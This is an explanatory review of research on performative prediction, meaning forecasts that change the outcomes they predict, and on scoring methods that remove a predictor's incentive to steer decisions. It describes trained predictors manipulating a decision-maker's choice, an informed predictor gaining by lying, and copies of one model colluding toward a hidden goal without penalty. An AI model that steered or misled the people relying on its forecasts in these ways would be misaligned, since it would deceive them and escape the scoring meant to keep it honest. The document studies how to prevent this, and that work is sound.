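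A stop-gradient wouldn't fix this. Suppose the predictor starts with the mistaken forecast that 95% of patients would die with extra care, and forecasts that 90% would die without it. The hospital doesn't provide the care, so the 90% forecast comes true and no data contradict the 95% forecast. This pair of forecasts is stable even without any attempt at manipulation.

Hudson reviews two earlier solutions. In one, from Chen and colleagues (2011), the decision-maker chooses at random, giving every action some chance. Dividing the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it removes that probability from the expected score. The predictor then does best by being honest about every action, and it gains nothing by changing the choice. But the decision-maker must sometimes take actions they believe to be terrible. Making those actions very rare reduces the harm, but training then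 needs far more data.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) let the expert choose the action and reward the expert in proportion to how much the decision-maker values the result. This openly rewards the expert for influencing events. The method requires a reliable measure of what the decision-maker values, and it can fail if the outcome changes their values or their ability to report them.

### Two predictors in competition

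Hudson's own solution asks at least two predictors for conditional forecasts and rewards each only for beating the others. With two predictors, the first one's score is

S₁ = s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the chosen action, q is the true probability, and s is an ordinary proper scoring rule. The second predictor's score is the same number with the opposite sign, so the two always add up to zero.

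Squared error shows why a more predictable world no longer pays. Each predictor's expected loss is its squared inaccuracy plus q(1 − q), the part that comes from uncertainty about the event. Subtracting one loss from the other gives

(p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)²

The uncertainty term is the same for both predictors, so it cancels. Making the event easier to predict helps the rival just as much.

The table applies this rule to the two projects, using logarithmic scores. Its figures are calculated from the scoring rule. Both predictors forecast 25% for the second project. The decision-maker considers only the most favorable forecast for each project, one of the decision rules Hudson analyzes.

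| Forecasts for the first project | Project chosen | First predictor's ordinary score | Second predictor's ordinary score | First predictor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | First | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Both say 20% | Second | −0.562 | −0.562 | 0 |
| First says 20%, second says 50% | First | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |

If the predictors lie together, neither earns a reward, and either could gain 0.223 by telling the truth instead. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker chooses the action that he or she would prefer knowing the truth. He also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind achieve this for every possible set of preferences, so honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

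The guarantee is weaker for actions that nobody takes, because predictors gain nothing by lying about them but usually lose nothing either, unless the lie is large enough for a rival to exploit. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can get honest forecasts for more actions by choosing at random among those they find acceptable. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this never requires taking a disastrous action. The decision-maker can handle a long list of actions by repeatedly splitting it in half and comparing the halves, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions.

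A designer could also use zero-sum scoring for a single public forecast. Suppose one predictor announces the fundraising campaign's chance of success, and a rival sees the announcement before giving a private forecast. If the first predictor announces 80%, the rival answers 68% and wins by 0.0144. If the first announces 60%, they tie. So the first predictor does best by announcing the stable forecast, even though it takes its full influence into account. If several forecasts are stable, it has no reason to prefer one to another.

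The order of the forecasts matters because a predictor that announces after its rival can win by moving the event away from the rival's forecast. Suppose each point on the predictor's forecast adds 0.8 points to the campaign's chance, the stable forecast is still 60%, and the rival has already committed to 60%. If the predictor announces 70%, the chance becomes 68%, so its forecast is off by two points and the rival's by eight. It follows from the loss formula that, in this linear case, the tactic works whenever each point on the forecast moves the chance by more than half a point.

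Hudson tested the conditional version in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker usually chose actions with high expected value, and Hudson deliberately rewarded the predictors during training for influencing that choice.

The first experiment compared ordinary scoring with two versions of zero-sum scoring. One trained a predictor against an identical copy of itself, and the other created two slightly different predictors by randomly switching off parts of the network. Ordinary scoring produced the most accurate predictions of the three about the chosen action, but accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With both zero-sum versions, accuracy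 across all the actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving and ended significantly higher than with ordinary scoring.

The second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate the choice. It compared the two zero-sum versions with stop-gradient training, which ignores the forecasts' effect on the choice. Competition between identical copies worked about as well as the stop-gradient, because the two methods produce nearly the same training updates. Competition between slightly different predictors removed the manipulation faster and more completely than the stop-gradient and led to better results for the decision-maker. But its advantage over competition between identical copies was not statistically significant.

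These results held up when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two predictors, or trained the models on historical data first. They show that a zero-sum reward can work when the incentive to manipulate is strong, but choosing among eight invented actions is far simpler than making a real decision. The second experiment also suggests that competition improves on a stop-gradient only if the competitors disagree.

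However, the theory assumes that the predictors have the same information. Suppose the true chances of success are 50% for the first project and 25% for the second, but only one predictor has this information. Its rival forecasts 50% for both, and the decision-maker chooses the project with the higher average forecast. If the informed predictor is honest, the first project goes ahead and the predictors tie. If it forecasts 20% for the first project instead, that project's average falls to 35%, below the second's 37.5%. The second project then goes ahead, and the informed predictor's expected logarithmic score is 0.131 higher than its rival's.

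Copies of one model would have the same information, but they might also reason as a single agent. Their combined reward is always zero, so the score gives them no joint incentive to lie or to be honest. If they had acquired some other goal, they could pursue it without lowering their total score.

### Many forecasters with little influence each

A designer could also reduce the incentive to steer by dividing the influence among many forecasters, as in the prediction market of Oesterheld and colleagues. If p is the forecast that equally weighted traders settle on and w is each trader's weight in the public average, squared error gives

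p − f(p) = w · f′(p) · (p − ½)

The error is proportional to w, so it approaches zero as each trader's share of the influence shrinks. In the fundraising example, the error falls from 12 points with a single forecaster to 3 points with two traders and 0.04 with a hundred. This approach works even if every trader is trying to maximize its score, so it requires no assumption about what the traders' training rewarded.

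It requires that people react gradually to the average forecast and that each trader considers only their own influence. The hospital's sharp threshold breaks the first condition. Suppose all the forecasters say 70%, the highest average that doesn't trigger extra care. Patients then have a 90% risk of death. Any forecaster who raises their forecast pushes the average over the threshold and cuts the risk to 20%, which makes their forecast much worse. Anyone who lowers theirs moves further from 90%. So nobody has a reason to change, and the average stays 20 points too low however many forecasters there are (worked out from the squared-error formula).

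Even when people react gradually, this approach leads only to forecasts that are close to stable. The market on the bank run could settle near 10% or near 90%, and no small trader could move it from one to the other.

### Using the influence for a declared goal

All these designs try to stop a predictor from gaining from its influence. But people often want a forecast to have an effect. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, give the example of schools that predict which students may not graduate so that they can help those students.

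Kim and Perdomo distinguish forecasting losses, such as squared error, from steering losses. A forecasting loss rewards accuracy whatever the outcome, while a steering loss can ignore accuracy and reward only a desired outcome, such as students graduating. They want to train one predictor that supports good decisions under many losses, so that nobody has to choose a goal before training.

The predictor estimates p̃(x, a), the probability of an outcome for a person with features x if the decision is a. A separate step takes a specified loss and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss according to these estimates. The predictor is a performative omnipredictor if, for every loss on a given list, the actual expected loss of these decisions is nearly as low as that of the best rule in a chosen comparison set.

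An exact model of the fundraising donors provides one set of estimates that can serve opposing goals when deciding which probability to announce.

| Declared goal | Announcement | Campaign's chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Low squared error | 80% | 68% |
| Success of the campaign | 100% | 76% |
| Failure of the campaign | 0% | 36% |

The stable forecast of 60% isn't in the table, but anyone with the estimates could find it by looking for an announcement that comes true. The estimates don't favor any of these goals. In this approach, whoever declares the goal is responsible for the steering, and others can see which goal they chose.

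Kim and Perdomo prove that an omnipredictor can be fairly simple even if the world is extremely complicated. It only has to predict the average loss correctly for the rules in the comparison set and for the decisions its own estimates recommend. If those predictions are accurate to within ε, the recommended decisions are at most 2ε worse than the best rule in the set. The training method repeatedly looks for a loss and a rule where the prediction fails, then corrects the estimates.

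These checks catch mistakes that an ordinary model can make. In one of Kim and Perdomo's examples, there are two types of people and two possible decisions. With numbers added for illustration, a person has an 80% chance of a good outcome if the decision suits their type and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Neither type nor decision predicts the outcome on its own, so a logistic regression that treats them as separate factors forecasts 50% for everyone. An omnipredictor couldn't do this, because it has to estimate correctly how well people do under the rule that gives each type the decision that suits it.

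The training data come from a randomized trial in which every person has the same chance of receiving each decision. This prevents false forecasts for actions that nobody takes, but a hospital would have to withhold care at random from some patients whom its doctors would normally treat. Kim and Perdomo leave learning from ordinary records as an open question.

The results also cover only yes-or-no outcomes and assume that decisions don't change who is in the population or what features people have, so they exclude applicants who change their behavior to get a better score. The method also doesn't directly apply to bank runs, where every depositor's choice affects the others, because it assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own features and the decision about them.

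### Who sets the goal

In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin consider forecasts that guide who receives a public service. They reject both making such forecasts accurate through self-fulfillment and letting the modeler use them to steer outcomes. One of their examples is pneumonia patients with asthma, who historically did well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on those records predicts a low risk of death for these patients. If doctors then send low-risk patients home, more of the patients with asthma will die.

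A modeler who wanted a forecast that comes true would look for one that leads to just enough treatment for the outcome to match it. Zezulka and Genin argue that this would mean forecasting a middling risk for patients who need intensive care, so that they receive middling care. The forecast would be accurate, but these patients would be worse off than if doctors knew how great their need was.

They object to steering partly because the people who use the forecasts can adapt to it. In an invented example, modelers want more women to receive job training in Graz, where employment officers reserve places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. The modelers therefore label more women as moderate risk. This works at first, but the officers notice the change and suspect that the scores are too low. They start reserving places for people with low scores, who are more often men, and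 the plan fails.

Zezulka and Genin argue that even if modelers declared their goal, as defenders of steering could suggest, officials who disagreed with it still couldn't use the scores to work out what other policies would do. The officials may also still be deciding what the goal should be, and scores built around one side's answer can't help them decide.

They recommend estimating each person's outcome with and without the service. In earlier work with Swiss data, they used such estimates to compare two policies for job training. One side in the debate wanted to help the people most likely to remain unemployed, while the other wanted to reduce unemployment as much as possible. Giving priority to the people at highest risk narrowed the gap between men and women without raising overall unemployment, because training helped those people more. Both sides could accept that policy, but they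 could not have learned this from forecasts of who would remain unemployed.

Zezulka and Genin see performative omnipredictors as a way to provide such estimates. The participants would first agree on a set of feasible policies, and each would state their goal precisely enough to measure. They could then see how each policy would perform on every participant's goal. However, the omnipredictor's guarantee covers only the losses used in training. Someone still has to decide which goals those losses represent, and people whose interests are left out may get poor estimates of the results that matter to them.

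The estimates must also leave the effects of each action unchanged. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that reading that a patient will do well in the hospital might make doctors careless, and that overhearing a forecast might make a patient respond less well to treatment. They expect these effects to be small if the people who make the decision don't provide the treatment and the forecasts stay private or are shared with care. A newspaper's forecast of a bank run can't meet the second condition, because the depositors whose behavior it predicts also read it.
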